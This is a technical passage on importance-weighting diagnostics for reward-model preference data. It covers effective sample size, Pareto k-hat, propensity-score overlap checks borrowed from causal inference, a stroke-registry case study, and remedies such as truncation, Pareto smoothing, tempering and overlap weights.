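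Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. A false alarm makes a particle filter do one unnecessary resampling step, so a crude measure of concentration is good enough. A developer who treats an ESS of 35 as equivalent to 35 target labels is making a much stronger claim, which for broken code would be wrong by a factor of more than six.

### The largest weight and the average weight

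An even simpler measure of concentration is the largest weight's share of the total:

$$Q = \frac{\max_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed $Q$ because a variance estimated from the weights is itself an importance-sampling estimate, and can fail for the same reasons as the estimate it is supposed to check. They require the average of $Q$ over many datasets of the same size to be below a threshold such as 0.01. A developer with one dataset has only one value of $Q$, and Vehtari and colleagues warn that $1/Q$ varies a lot even between large datasets.

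The ESS always lies between $1/Q$ and $1/Q^2$, so a largest share of 1% guarantees an ESS of at least 100. In the toy dataset the largest share is only 5%, but ten medical pairs each have that share, so together they carry half the weight. Adding up the shares of the ten or twenty heaviest examples would show this concentration.

Neither $Q$ nor the ESS would reveal the problem in Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, where every observed weight is 0.5 until the sample includes one special point. Equal weights make $Q$ small and the ESS as large as possible, but their average is 0.5 when it should be 1.

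The mean weight is worth checking because it can reveal that the dataset is missing part of the target. If the source has no support for 30% of the target, the mean weight converges to 0.7. A low mean can also occur when the source covers the missing part but produces it too rarely for any examples to appear in the dataset. The weights alone can't show which explanation is right, but in either case the dataset does not represent the target.

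Checking whether the weights average 1 can also reveal mistakes in the calculation. Language models give normalized probabilities, so the weights between two of them should average 1. If the source model generated its responses at a low temperature, which favors the most likely tokens, but the developer computed the weights from the model's ordinary probabilities, the denominators will be wrong and the average will usually differ from 1.

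An average weight near 1 is much weaker evidence that the weights are right than an average far from 1 is that they are wrong. If every example gets a weight of 1, the average is exactly 1 but the weights don't correct anything. In the toy dataset, the weights have to average 1 because the source shares are counts from the same 100 pairs. Some methods for estimating density ratios also force the average to be 1 on the source data, so the check can't fail. With heavy-tailed weights, most datasets have an average below 1 and a few have one far above it, so an average near 1 in a single dataset may be luck.

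### Is the variance finite?

The ESS and the standard error both assume that the weights come from a distribution with finite variance. Any finite sample has finite variance, so a developer has to judge from the largest weights whether the distribution does too. Suppose that, for large $t$, the probability of a weight above $t$ is proportional to $t^{-1/k}$. Weights above $2t$ are then 16 times rarer than weights above $t$ if $k = 0.25$, 4 times rarer if $k = 0.5$, and twice as rare if $k = 1$. The variance is finite if $k$ is below 1/2, and the mean is finite if $k$ is below 1.

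Vehtari and colleagues describe two tests built on this. John Monahan's test (1993) estimates $k$ with Hill's estimator, the average of $\log(w_i/u)$ over the weights above a threshold $u$. Siem Jan Koopman, Neil Shephard and Drew Creal (2009) fit a tail distribution by maximum likelihood and test whether $k$ is below 1/2. To choose the threshold, they plot $k$ estimates for many thresholds and look for a sensible one, which is hard to automate.

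For text, the density ratio has finite variance if the source gives every possible response some probability. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, and developers cap the length of its responses, so the number of possible responses is finite and the ratio has a maximum. The variance may still be so large that any sample of realistic size would behave as if it were infinite.

Vehtari and colleagues demonstrate this with a normal target and a source that has heavier tails (a Student-t distribution), so the ratio always has an upper limit. They drew 10,000 samples and raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. By 128 dimensions, all but a few weights were practically zero. By 512, the error was shrinking so slowly that halving it would take about 16 times as many samples, instead of the usual four. At 1,024, the upper limit on the ratio was about $2 \times 10^{77}$, and no sample came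 close to it. The weights have finite variance in all of these cases, so a developer who relied on a test for finite variance would wrongly trust the result.

### Measuring the tail with Pareto k-hat

Vehtari and colleagues also estimate $k$ from the largest weights, but they use its value rather than only checking whether it is above or below 1/2. The estimate, called Pareto k-hat, measures how heavy the tail appears at the current sample size.

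The calculation begins by sorting the $n$ weights and keeping the largest $M$, where $M$ is the smaller of $0.2n$ and $3\sqrt{n}$, rounded down. The largest weight that does not make the cut becomes the threshold $u$. This rule came out of extensive experiments, and the results are not very sensitive to it. The next step is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the $M$ large weights. Its density is

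$$p(w \mid u,\sigma,k) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1 + k\,\frac{w-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k-1}, \qquad w > u$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the tail and $k$ its shape. A theorem from the 1970s justifies this choice: above a high enough threshold, the tails of most textbook distributions are close to this form. The fit uses a fast approximate Bayesian method by Jin Zhang and Michael Stephens. Because $k$ is hard to estimate from a handful of weights, the last step pulls the estimate toward 0.5, as if ten more tail weights had supported that value:

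$$\hat k = \frac{M\,\hat k_{\text{fit}} + 10 \times 0.5}{M+10}$$

The estimate is reliable, by their rule, if k-hat is below the smaller of $1 - 1/\log_{10} n$ and 0.7.

| Number of weights | Weights in the tail, $M$ | Influence of the pull toward 0.5 | Threshold for k-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 10% | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 0.7 (0.75 without the cap) |

With 100 weights the pull is strong, but it is toward the threshold itself, so it can't move an estimate from one side of the threshold to the other. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the same rule and notes that the threshold reaches 0.7 at about 2,200 draws.

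### Where the thresholds come from

For heavy tails, with $k$ clearly between 0.5 and 1, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{k-1}$. Vehtari and colleagues require this factor to be at most one tenth, so $n$ must be at least $10^{1/(1-k)}$. This is 100 weights for $k = 0.5$, about 2,200 for 0.7, 100,000 for 0.8 and ten billion for 0.9. For a given $n$, the threshold for $k$ is therefore $1 - 1/\log_{10} n$. They say the factor of ten is an ad hoc choice that fit their experiments.

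The cap of 0.7 has a separate justification. The method replaces the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted tail, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. Above about 0.7, the bias exceeds the random error however many samples there are, so the standard error, which measures only random error, understates the total error. Halving the error also takes about ten times as much data at $k = 0.7$ and about a thousand times as much at $k = 0.9$.

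Simulations testing the sample-size rule used pairs of exponential distributions whose ratio has an exactly known $k$. The estimate was repeated 10,000 times for values of $k$ from 0.1 to 0.95 to find how many samples brought the typical error down to 0.05. The results closely matched the theory. Further simulations used normal and Student-t distributions in up to 64 dimensions, whose ratios are not exactly Pareto-shaped, and the results were similar.

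A more realistic test used models that predict the levels of 105 proteins in 283 breast tumor samples. To estimate how well each model would predict a tumor it had not seen, the researchers reweighted the existing results, which took less than a minute. Refitting the models without each tumor in turn would have taken 125 days. The standard errors were accurate where k-hat was below 0.7 but failed above it. Across two versions of each model, k-hat exceeded 0.7 in 405 cases, fewer than one in 100. Recomputing those cases exactly took 42 hours.

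These tests support a threshold of 0.7 for smoothed weights. A developer should be more cautious with raw weights, since Vehtari and colleagues found the ESS of raw weights highly unreliable once k-hat was above 0.5. The tests involved statistical models with numerical parameters, not text, so whether 0.7 is the right threshold for language model responses would need to be tested separately.

The lognormal weights discussed earlier always have finite variance, and far enough out their tail has $k = 0$, but in a sample of 10,000 the largest 300 look like a power law. A rough calculation from the quantiles puts k-hat near 0.4 when the log weight has a standard deviation of 1.41, as for single 200-token responses from two closely matched models. It is near 0.6 for pairs of such responses, where the standard deviation is 2, and near 1 when the standard deviation is 3. A passing k-hat means that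 the standard error is believable, but that error can still be large. The pairs would usually pass, although their ESS is only about 180 out of 10,000.

### When k-hat is wrong

For a ratio with an upper limit, k-hat can be too pessimistic in small samples. Vehtari and colleagues compared three combinations of source and target with the same 100 draws each, and got k-hat values of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.64. With many more draws, the values became 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28. In the last case, the weights had reached their upper limit, but 100 draws were too few to show this. A developer who gets a borderline value may therefore learn more by recomputing it on a larger sample.

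Missing a heavy tail is the more dangerous error, and it can happen when the sample contains no examples with large weights. Vehtari and colleagues accept that one could construct such a case, as Chatterjee and Diaconis did, but say they have never seen one in a simulation or application except with very small samples. Their experience is mostly with sources designed to approximate the target, so it is less reassuring for preference data, where the target may include a writing style that the source model hardly ever produced.

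K-hat also requires weights that vary continuously. The toy dataset has only three distinct weights, and its 20 largest are ten weights of 5 and ten of 1, so a k-hat fitted to them would be meaningless. When weights are based on a few prompt types or rater groups, counting the examples in each group is more informative.

If k-hat is high, the remedy may be a better source distribution. In *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference*, Timonen, Siccha and colleagues (2022) fit models with a quick, approximate equation solver and then weight the results toward those of a more accurate one. They warn that modifying the weights cannot correct for a source too far from the target. When k-hat is too high, they rerun the whole fit with a better solver. The equivalent for preference data would be to collect new labels on responses closer to the target.

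### The same weights for a different quantity

The k-hat described so far measures only the weights, but a developer wants to estimate a loss or a gradient. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Paananen, Piironen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the common weights $w$ from the expectation-specific weights $w \cdot g$, where $g$ is the loss or gradient for each example. A self-normalized estimate is the average of $w \cdot g$ divided by the average of $w$, so it is unstable if either average is. Vehtari and colleagues compute k-hat for $w$ and for both tails of $w \cdot g$, since $g$ can be negative, and use the largest value.

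One of their simulations shows how much k-hat can depend on the quantity being estimated. The target was an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the source was one with mean 1/2. With 100,000 draws, the average k-hat was 0.50 for the weights alone. It was 0.62 for estimating the target's mean, which passes, and 0.76 for estimating its mean square, which fails.

If $w$ has a tail of shape $k$ and the size of $g$ grows in proportion to $w^a$, then $w \cdot g$ has a tail of shape $k(1+a)$. Weights with $k = 0.5$ are therefore acceptable for a quantity that does not grow with the weight, but borderline for one that grows as $w^{0.4}$. If $g$ is bounded, as a win rate is, multiplying by it can't make the tail heavier, so checking the weights is enough.

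The reward-model loss is unbounded. When the model ranks a pair in the wrong order by a large margin, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the score gap. The model will probably make its worst mistakes on pairs unlike most of its training data, which often have large weights too. The product of weight and loss can therefore have a much heavier tail than the weights alone.

Training depends on gradients, which have one component per model parameter, so it is more practical to run k-hat on each pair's weight times the length of its gradient than on every component. No component can be larger than the length, so a thin tail here suggests that all the components have thin tails too. A huge weight does little harm to the current step if the model already ranks the pair correctly and the pair's gradient is close to zero. Gradients change as the model learns, so the check needs repeating during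 training. For the correction term that uses the difference between the losses under an AI label and a human label, the quantity to check is the weight times that difference.

All of these diagnostics assume the weights are correct. If a developer estimates the density ratio with a method too crude to detect how source and target differ, the weights will be nearly equal and every check may pass. The weights also contain no information about whether target raters would label the same pairs differently.

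| Diagnostic | What to compute | What it detects | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$ | Weight concentrated on few examples | The quantity being estimated; missed regions; infinite variance |
| Standard error or interval | $\sqrt{\sum \bar w_i^2 (g_i-\hat g_{\text{SN}})^2}$ | Random error in one particular estimate | Missed regions; bias; too small when the tail is heavy |
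| Largest weight's share | $\max w_i / \sum w_i$ | One dominant example | Several heavy examples that share the weight; missed regions |
| Mean weight | $\sum w_i / n$, which should be 1 | Missed regions; lack of support; miscalculated densities | Weights that average 1 by construction; errors that cancel |
| Finite-variance test | Whether $k$ is below 1/2 | Tails too heavy for ordinary standard errors | Ratios with an upper limit too high to matter in practice |
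| Pareto k-hat of the weights | Shape of the $M$ largest weights | Slow convergence at the present sample size | Large weights that have not appeared yet; weights with few distinct values |
| Pareto k-hat of weight × loss or gradient | The same fit, on the product | Large weights on examples with large losses | Examples that have not appeared yet; changes later in training |

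## How do causal inference researchers detect poor overlap?

Unlabelled examples from the target can reveal problems that are not visible in the weights. In the earlier example, 1,000 source draws missed 90% of the target, so about 900 in every 1,000 target examples would resemble none of those draws. Causal inference researchers routinely have data on both treated and untreated patients. Before comparing the two groups, they check whether the untreated group contains people similar to the treated patients.

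### The propensity score is the density ratio in another form

Suppose a developer pools source and target examples, and let $\rho$ be the target's share of the pool. The propensity score $e(x)$ is the probability that an example with features $x$ came from the target. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}$$

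A classifier that estimates these probabilities therefore also provides the weights. If the developer pools the 100 pairs of the toy dataset with 100 target prompts, the scores are 20/80 = 0.25 for coding, 0.5 for fiction and 50/60 = 0.83 for medical prompts. The odds are 1/3, 1 and 5, the same as the weights. With 1,000 target prompts in the pool, the weights stay the same but the scores rise to 0.77, 0.91 and 0.98, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of the pool.

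The closest problem in causal inference is estimating the average treatment effect on the treated, or how much a treatment changed outcomes for the people who received it. Researchers know how these people fared with the treatment and must estimate how they would have fared without it. *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard solution, which gives each untreated person the weight $e/(1-e)$ so that the untreated group resembles the treated one. In preference data, the source corresponds to the untreated group and the target to the treated group. The method also assumes that people with the same features would have the same average outcome without treatment in either group, which is the counterpart of the covariate shift assumption.

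When reweighting source pairs toward a target, only scores near 1 produce very large weights. A source pair with a score of 0.01 appropriately gets almost no weight, because it is unlike the target. If the pool contains equal numbers of source and target pairs, a score of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a score of 0.999 gives 999, so a tiny error in the classifier's score can change the weight tenfold. Estimating an effect on a whole population is harder because scores near 0 also produce very large weights. Much of the standard advice, such as keeping only scores between 0.1 and 0.9, was written for that problem.

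### Impossible cases and missing ones

*Causal inference in absence of positivity* (Matsouaka and Zhou, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of positivity violation. In a structural violation, certain cases cannot occur. If a protocol rules out a cancer drug for some patients, no amount of hospital data will show how those patients fare on it. In a random violation, which other researchers call a practical one, the cases can occur but the sample happens to contain few or none. A larger sample can fix this, but a structural violation requires a different data source or a different question.

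Practical violations can make confidence intervals much less reliable. *Augmented Weighted Estimators Dealing with Practical Positivity Violation* reports a simulation with pupils grouped into schools. When 26% of the schools had practical violations, nominal 95% intervals from ordinary weighting contained the true value of one coefficient 91% of the time. When 80% of the schools did, coverage fell to 74%.

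If the source model had a limit of 500 tokens and the target includes longer answers, the overlap violation is structural. Sampling methods that discard the least likely tokens also make some responses impossible. Otherwise, a language model gives every permitted response some probability, so any gap is formally a practical violation. But a style of answer that the source produces once in $10^{30}$ draws will be missing from every dataset anyone collects, so for long texts the distinction matters less than the number of samples needed to fill the gap.

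### What the checks need

Most of the checks need no labels, so a developer can run them before paying for any.

| Check | Input | Preference labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Score histograms | Features of source and target examples; a propensity model | No |
| Covariate balance | Features of both; the weights | No |
| Parametric bootstrap | Features of both; a propensity model and an outcome model | Yes |
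| O-value | Independent draws of features with a source or target tag; any classifier | No |
| Generalizability index | Propensity scores for the sample and the target population | No |

Researchers often skip these checks. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of published studies, found that 68% did not mention positivity and only 25% reported checking for violations of it.

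### Histograms and balance

Researchers usually plot a histogram of the estimated scores for each group and check how well the two overlap. For reweighting, the worrying pattern is many target examples with scores near 1 and hardly any source examples at the same scores. An ordinary axis squeezes the largest weights together. If the pool has equal numbers of source and target examples, the bar from 0.95 to 1 covers every weight from 19 to infinity. Plotting the log odds instead spreads these examples out.

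The plot is only as reliable as the propensity model. With more features than examples, a logistic regression can perfectly separate two random halves of the same dataset, even though they overlap, so researchers should compute the scores on held-out examples. A model that is too crude can miss real differences between the groups and make overlap look better than it is.

In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2008) simulated a survey in which half the people responded. The population mean was 210, but the mean among respondents was 200. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the variables that determined who responded. In one sample, the fitted scores of respondents and nonrespondents differed only moderately, and a standard test gave little reason to change the model. Yet across samples of 1,000 people, the weighted estimate had a root-mean-square error of 12.1, compared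 with 1.8 under the correct model and about 10 for the unweighted respondent mean. The median error was only 2.8, so most of the error came from occasional samples with a few enormous weights. More data made the problem worse, since the root-mean-square error was only 8.4 in samples of 200.

A balance check compares the features of the two groups before and after weighting. For a feature $x$, the usual measure is the standardized difference

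$$\frac{\sum_i \bar w_i x_i - \bar x_T}{s_T}$$

where $\bar w_i$ are the normalized weights, and $\bar x_T$ and $s_T$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the target sample. In the toy dataset, medical prompts make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. Weighting reduces it to zero.

This check can catch wrong weights, which the ESS and k-hat cannot. It also reveals the missed region if the developer measures a feature that marks it. If 90% of target answers have the feature and no source answer does, the difference is three standard deviations, and reweighting the source answers cannot reduce it.

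Matsouaka and Zhou note that weighting can sometimes balance the features even where overlap is limited, so good balance does not rule out poor overlap. Suppose the toy dataset had 60 coding pairs, 39 fiction pairs and one medical pair. Giving the medical pair a weight of 50 would balance the prompt types perfectly, but half of the total weight would be on one label and the ESS would be about 4. Checking balance on each feature separately can also miss an absent combination of features. For example, the weighted data may have the right average length and the right share of medical prompts but contain no long medical answers.

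### Simulating the damage

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing and responding to violations in the positivity assumption*, proposed using a parametric bootstrap to directly measure the bias that poor overlap causes. The analyst fits a propensity model and an outcome model, treats both as the truth, and calculates the answer they imply. The analyst then simulates many datasets from the two models and applies the estimator to each. If the average estimate differs from the known answer, the estimator is biased in data of this kind.

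If the outcome model still has raters choosing the longer medical answer 30% of the time in the version of the toy dataset with one medical pair in 100, the implied answer is 49%, as before. About 37% of the simulated datasets contain no medical pair, and in those the self-normalized estimate averages 68%, the rate for coding and fiction together. The overall bias is therefore about 7 percentage points, a figure that neither a balance check nor the ESS would provide.

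The weakness of this check is that it relies on the outcome model, which has to extrapolate where there is almost no data. If the model predicted 68% for medical prompts, the simulated bias would be zero. A large simulated bias is a good reason to distrust the correction, but a small one may only mean that the outcome model's errors are hiding the bias.

### A test that can only raise the alarm

Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, developed a test that is valid no matter how poor the propensity model is. They define the overlap slack $O^*$ as the largest number for which every propensity score lies between $O^*$ and $1-O^*$. Their O-value is an upper confidence bound on $O^*$.

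Good overlap limits how different the two groups can be. If every score lies between $O^*$ and $1-O^*$, no classifier can identify the group with accuracy above $1-O^*$. The analyst trains a classifier on half of the data and tests it on the other half. If it is right on 970 of 1,000 test examples, its true accuracy is at least about 96% with 95% confidence, so $O^*$ is at most about 0.04. The full method uses a sharper version of this bound and three other bounds, which compare the scores' means, tails and ranks.

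A small O-value is strong evidence of poor overlap, but a large one doesn't show that overlap is adequate, because the sample can always miss a rare region with extreme scores. In *Testing Limited Overlap*, Ma, Sasaki and Wang (2024) propose a test based on a few extreme scores. Rejecting its null hypothesis indicates that overlap is adequate or nearly so. Given the limit that Lei and colleagues describe, any such conclusion must depend on some assumption about how the scores behave near 0 and 1.

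The O-value also needs adapting for reweighting, because it counts scores near 0 as failures. Suppose half of the source prompts are about coding and half are medical, and the target is entirely medical. Coding prompts have a score of 0, so $O^*$ is 0, yet no weight exceeds 2 and half of the data remains usable. A one-sided version would use only the ratio that matters. For any region $A$,

$$\max_x w(x) \;\ge\; \frac{P_T(A)}{P_S(A)}$$

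If 5% of target examples but only 0.1% of source examples have scores above some cutoff, at least one possible example has a weight of 50 or more. Preference datasets often contain several pairs for one prompt, so the independence assumption may not hold. It is safer to split the data by prompt and count prompts rather than pairs.

### Does the sample resemble the population?

Education researchers face a similar question when they ask whether the schools in an experiment resemble the schools where they hope to apply its results. The index of Tipton (2014), in *How Generalizable Is Your Experiment?*, answers it with one number, calculated from the propensity scores of the two groups. With the scores sorted into bins that hold shares $p_j$ of the sample and $q_j$ of the population, it is

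$$\beta = \sum_j \sqrt{p_j\, q_j}$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty in DPO.) *Measuring Clinical Trial Generalizability* lists it alongside a simpler measure by Elizabeth Stuart and colleagues, the standardized difference between the groups' average scores.

The index is 0.87 for the toy dataset and 0.32 for the sample that misses 90% of the target, so it detects a failure that the ESS does not. However, the index is the same in both directions, while the usable fraction of the toy dataset is 35% in one direction and 47% in the other.

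The index also barely changes when the source nearly misses a small region of the target. Suppose 1% of the target lies where the source puts one draw in a million. The index is 0.995, but examples there have a weight of 10,000 and the usable fraction is about 1%. Which number is more useful depends on the purpose. Ignoring that region would change an average win rate by at most one percentage point, so the index gives a fair picture unless the region contains the medical emergencies.

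### Why more features make overlap worse

The covariate shift assumption is more plausible when the developer accounts for more of what raters respond to, which is a reason to use every available feature. However, more features also make it easier to tell source from target. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same tension for medical and social data, and *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how severe it becomes.

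They study strict overlap, the condition that every score lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. For an equal pool with $p$ features, they prove that the average difference between the groups' feature means satisfies

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\big|\mu_T^{(k)}-\mu_S^{(k)}\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the features are correlated. For features with unit variance, it is 1 if they are independent and $p$ if they are perfectly correlated. With independent features and $\eta = 0.1$, the average difference can be at most 0.27 standard deviations for 100 features, 0.08 for 1,000 and 0.03 for 10,000. Collecting more examples does not change these limits, because they apply to the populations rather than the samples.

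One slightly unusual word is weak evidence of which model wrote a response, but hundreds of them together may identify the model. Strict overlap limits the total evidence, so the more independent features there are, the less evidence each can provide on average. This per-feature limit need not tighten if the features are highly correlated, because a thousand measures of length, for example, provide little more evidence than one.

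The one-sided version is easy to derive for text, because the KL divergence $D$ is an average of log weights and so cannot exceed the log of the largest weight. If no weight is above 9, $D$ is at most 2.2. When two models' log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, each token adds about 0.005 to $D$, which reaches this limit after roughly 440 tokens, or 220 for each response in a pair. Raising the limit on the weights to 100 only about doubles those lengths.

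Reweighting can still work when strict overlap fails. D'Amour and colleagues point out that two normal distributions with different means violate strict overlap for every $\eta$, even with a single feature. Yet if the means are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the usable fraction of the data is still 99%. Long texts, however, also fail the milder requirement of a tolerable variance, as the earlier token calculations showed.

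### Adjusting for less than everything

Despite this result, a developer may not need the density ratio of the whole text. D'Amour and colleagues discuss two types of summaries that could replace the full set of features. A balancing score captures everything that distinguishes the groups. For example, if the source and target differ only in their mix of prompt types, weighting by prompt type is enough. A prognostic score captures everything that affects the outcome.

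The prognostic score is the more promising option for text. Suppose the target model writes curly quotation marks and the source model writes straight ones. A classifier could separate them perfectly, and the density ratio of the full text would be useless. If raters do not care about quotation marks, the developer can leave them out and weight by what raters do care about, such as accuracy, length and tone. Causal inference researchers give the same advice about variables that predict the treatment but have no other connection to the outcome. For a summary $r$ of the text, and as long as the source covers the target,

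$$\frac{p_T(r)}{p_S(r)} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[w \mid r\big]$$

The new weight is the average of the old weights among source examples with the same summary. Averaging can lower the variance of the weights but never raise it. Lei and colleagues prove that overlap in a summary is at least as good as overlap in the full features.

It is hard to know which features the summary can leave out. If raters react to a discarded feature, source and target labels can differ even when the summaries match, and unlabelled target data can't be used to detect this. A win rate depends only on the labels, but a reward model's training loss also depends on the scores the model gives to each text. A summary used for training therefore has to include whatever the reward model responds to, as well as whatever raters respond to. For example, if the model has learned to favor straight quotation marks, weights that don't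 account for them will give the wrong loss on the target.

### A stroke registry with 94 effective patients

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used the records of 44,894 Korean patients to try to learn a better policy for prescribing drugs to prevent further strokes. The policy chose among six drug strategies at two points, during acute care and at discharge. To estimate how patients would have fared under it, one can weight each patient by the policy's probability of choosing the treatments the patient received, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing them. The effective sample size (ESS) of these weights was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, and the largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$.

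Rare treatments cannot fully explain the collapse, though Rhee attributes it to them because only 2.5% of patients went home with an anticoagulant alone. If every patient had a 2.5% chance of this treatment at both points, no weight would exceed 40 × 40 = 1,600. A weight near $10^{15}$ requires estimated probabilities averaging about one in 30 million at each point, for treatments the patient actually received.

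Correct weights average 1, so on average at most one in $t$ exceeds $t$. If the weights were correct, the chance of finding even one this large among 44,894 patients would be below one in 20 billion. The estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices must therefore have been badly wrong for some patients, whatever the true overlap was. An ESS of 0.21% was a good reason to reject the weights, but it was not enough to distinguish poor overlap from a poor propensity model.

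The same study shows why propensity scores need to be converted into density ratios. In an analysis of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, Rhee found that only 22% of patients had a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9, and the rest scored above 0.9. However, 90.2% of patients received a statin, so a patient with typical features would have a score of about 0.9 and a density ratio of about 1. About 96% of patients had scores between 0.01 and 0.99, and a score of 0.99 corresponds to a ratio of about 11. Overlap was therefore better than the 22% suggests, though the comparison still relied on only 4,403 patients who did not receive a statin.

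With weighting ruled out, Rhee evaluated the drug policy using a model of patients' outcomes. The policy showed a small advantage over the doctors (p = 0.048), but the advantage was no longer significant after adjusting for how ill patients had been at the start (p = 0.13), so the outcome model could not simply be trusted in place of the weights.

Rhee compares the ESS with a "commonly recommended" minimum of 10% of the sample and credits that figure to Kang and Schafer, but their article gives no threshold for the ESS. It warns against a few enormous weights and says that a good analyst would not use a simple weighted estimate if the weights were too extreme, without defining "too extreme." The registry would fail any reasonable threshold, so the missing source doesn't affect that result. It would matter in a borderline case, especially since 10% is ten pairs in the toy dataset and almost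 4,500 patients in the registry.

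## What can be done about extreme weights, and what does each remedy change?

Rhee gave up on weighting the stroke registry, but a developer with extreme weights has less drastic options. They can shrink the large weights, drop examples, add a model of the outcome, or collect different data.

Suppose five labelled pairs have weights of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 50. The last pair has 93% of the total weight, and the effective sample size (ESS) is 1.15. If the weights are correct, fewer than one in ten datasets of five pairs would contain a weight of 50 or more.

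If the developer replaces each weight $w(z)$ with another weight $v(z)$, the new weights are exactly right for a different target, whose density is proportional to $v(z)\,p_S(z)$. The developer can either treat the gap between this effective target and the intended one as bias, or announce the effective target as the new goal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, consider this distinction extremely important. They describe truncation as giving a biased estimate for the original target, and trimming as changing the target.

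### Capping, smoothing and tempering

Truncation replaces $w$ with $\min(w, c)$, so the effective target is proportional to $\min(p_T,\, c\,p_S)$. In the toy dataset of coding, fiction and medical pairs, a cap of 2 lowers the medical pairs' share of the total weight from 50% to 29%. The estimated rate at which raters choose the longer response becomes 57%, between the source rate of 69% and the target rate of 49%.

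Ionides proposed in 2008 to cap weights at $\sqrt{n}$ times the average weight. This guarantees a finite variance, and under weak conditions the estimate still converges to the right value. However, the cap only affects pairs whose share of the total weight exceeds $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1% for 10,000 pairs but 45% for five. In the small example, the cap is 24 and the last pair still has 87% of the weight. Vehtari and colleagues found that the rule biases both the estimate and its standard error because it reduces all the largest weights to the same value.

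Their alternative, Pareto smoothing, starts from the same fit as k-hat. It replaces the $M$ largest weights, in order from smallest to largest, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted tail:

$$v_{(j)} = u + \frac{\sigma}{k}\left[\left(1-\frac{j-1/2}{M}\right)^{-k} - 1\right], \qquad j = 1,\dots,M$$

Pareto smoothing then caps the smoothed weights at the largest raw weight. Suppose the fit to the 20 largest of 100 weights gives $u = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $k = 0.5$. The three largest weights become 5.7, 7.3 and 12.6, even if the largest raw weight was 50. With only five weights, $M$ is 1 and there is no tail to fit. Vehtari and colleagues report that raw, truncated and smoothed weights all work well when k-hat is below 1/3. Between 0.5 and 0.7, smoothed weights are still useful, while the bias of truncation grows faster.

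Tempering replaces $w$ with $w^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The effective target is then proportional to $p_S^{1-\lambda}\,p_T^{\lambda}$, which lies between the source and target distributions. If the weights are lognormal, the usable fraction of the data rises from $e^{-s^2}$ to $e^{-\lambda^2 s^2}$. For the pairs of 200-token responses discussed earlier, where $s = 2$, setting $\lambda = 1/2$ raises this fraction from 2% to 37%. But the average of $\log w$ under the effective target is 0, halfway between −2 in the source and +2 in the target, so tempering makes only half the correction.

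In training, a partial correction does lasting harm only if the model is misspecified. Otherwise, every $\lambda$ leads to the same parameters with enough data, as Zhang and colleagues show for linear regression in their work on model averaging.

Statisticians often choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on source data, using the raw weights so that the held-out error estimates error on the target distribution. This brings back the original problem, since one heavily weighted held-out pair can determine the choice. Zhang and colleagues instead fit the model at several values of $\lambda$ and average the fits, which often predicted better in their simulations than choosing a single value. Other researchers pick the $\lambda$ that gives a desired ESS.

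A cruder method is to sort examples into a few groups by propensity score and give every example in a group the same weight. Kang and Schafer tried this with five groups in a simulated survey where the analyst's score model was wrong. With samples of 1,000, the root-mean-square error fell from 12.1 to 3.2. They also replaced the logistic regression with a model less sensitive to outliers, which cut the error of ordinary weighting by nearly half. This change is worth trying before the other remedies because it improves the scores.

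### The relative density ratio and overlap weights

Machine learning researchers and causal inference researchers have arrived at the same curve for different reasons. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, proposed comparing the target with a mixture of target and source:

$$r_\alpha = \frac{p_T}{\alpha\,p_T + (1-\alpha)\,p_S} = \frac{w}{\alpha w + 1 - \alpha}$$

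This relative density ratio is always smoother than the ordinary ratio, so it is easier to estimate from samples. *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021) notes that the relative ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$. With an equal mixture, $\alpha = 1/2$, the weight of 50 becomes 1.96.

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky developed overlap weights for comparing treated and untreated patients. In the terms used here, each source example gets its propensity score $e$ as its weight, and each target example gets $1-e$. If $\rho$ is the target's share of the pool, Bayes' rule gives

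$$e = \frac{\rho\,p_T}{\rho\,p_T + (1-\rho)\,p_S} = \rho\,r_\rho$$

When the pool is half target and half source, the source-side overlap weight is half of $r_{1/2}$. This factor of one half cancels in any normalized estimate, so the two methods give identical results. For the five pairs, the scores are 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.98, and doubling them gives the relative density ratios.

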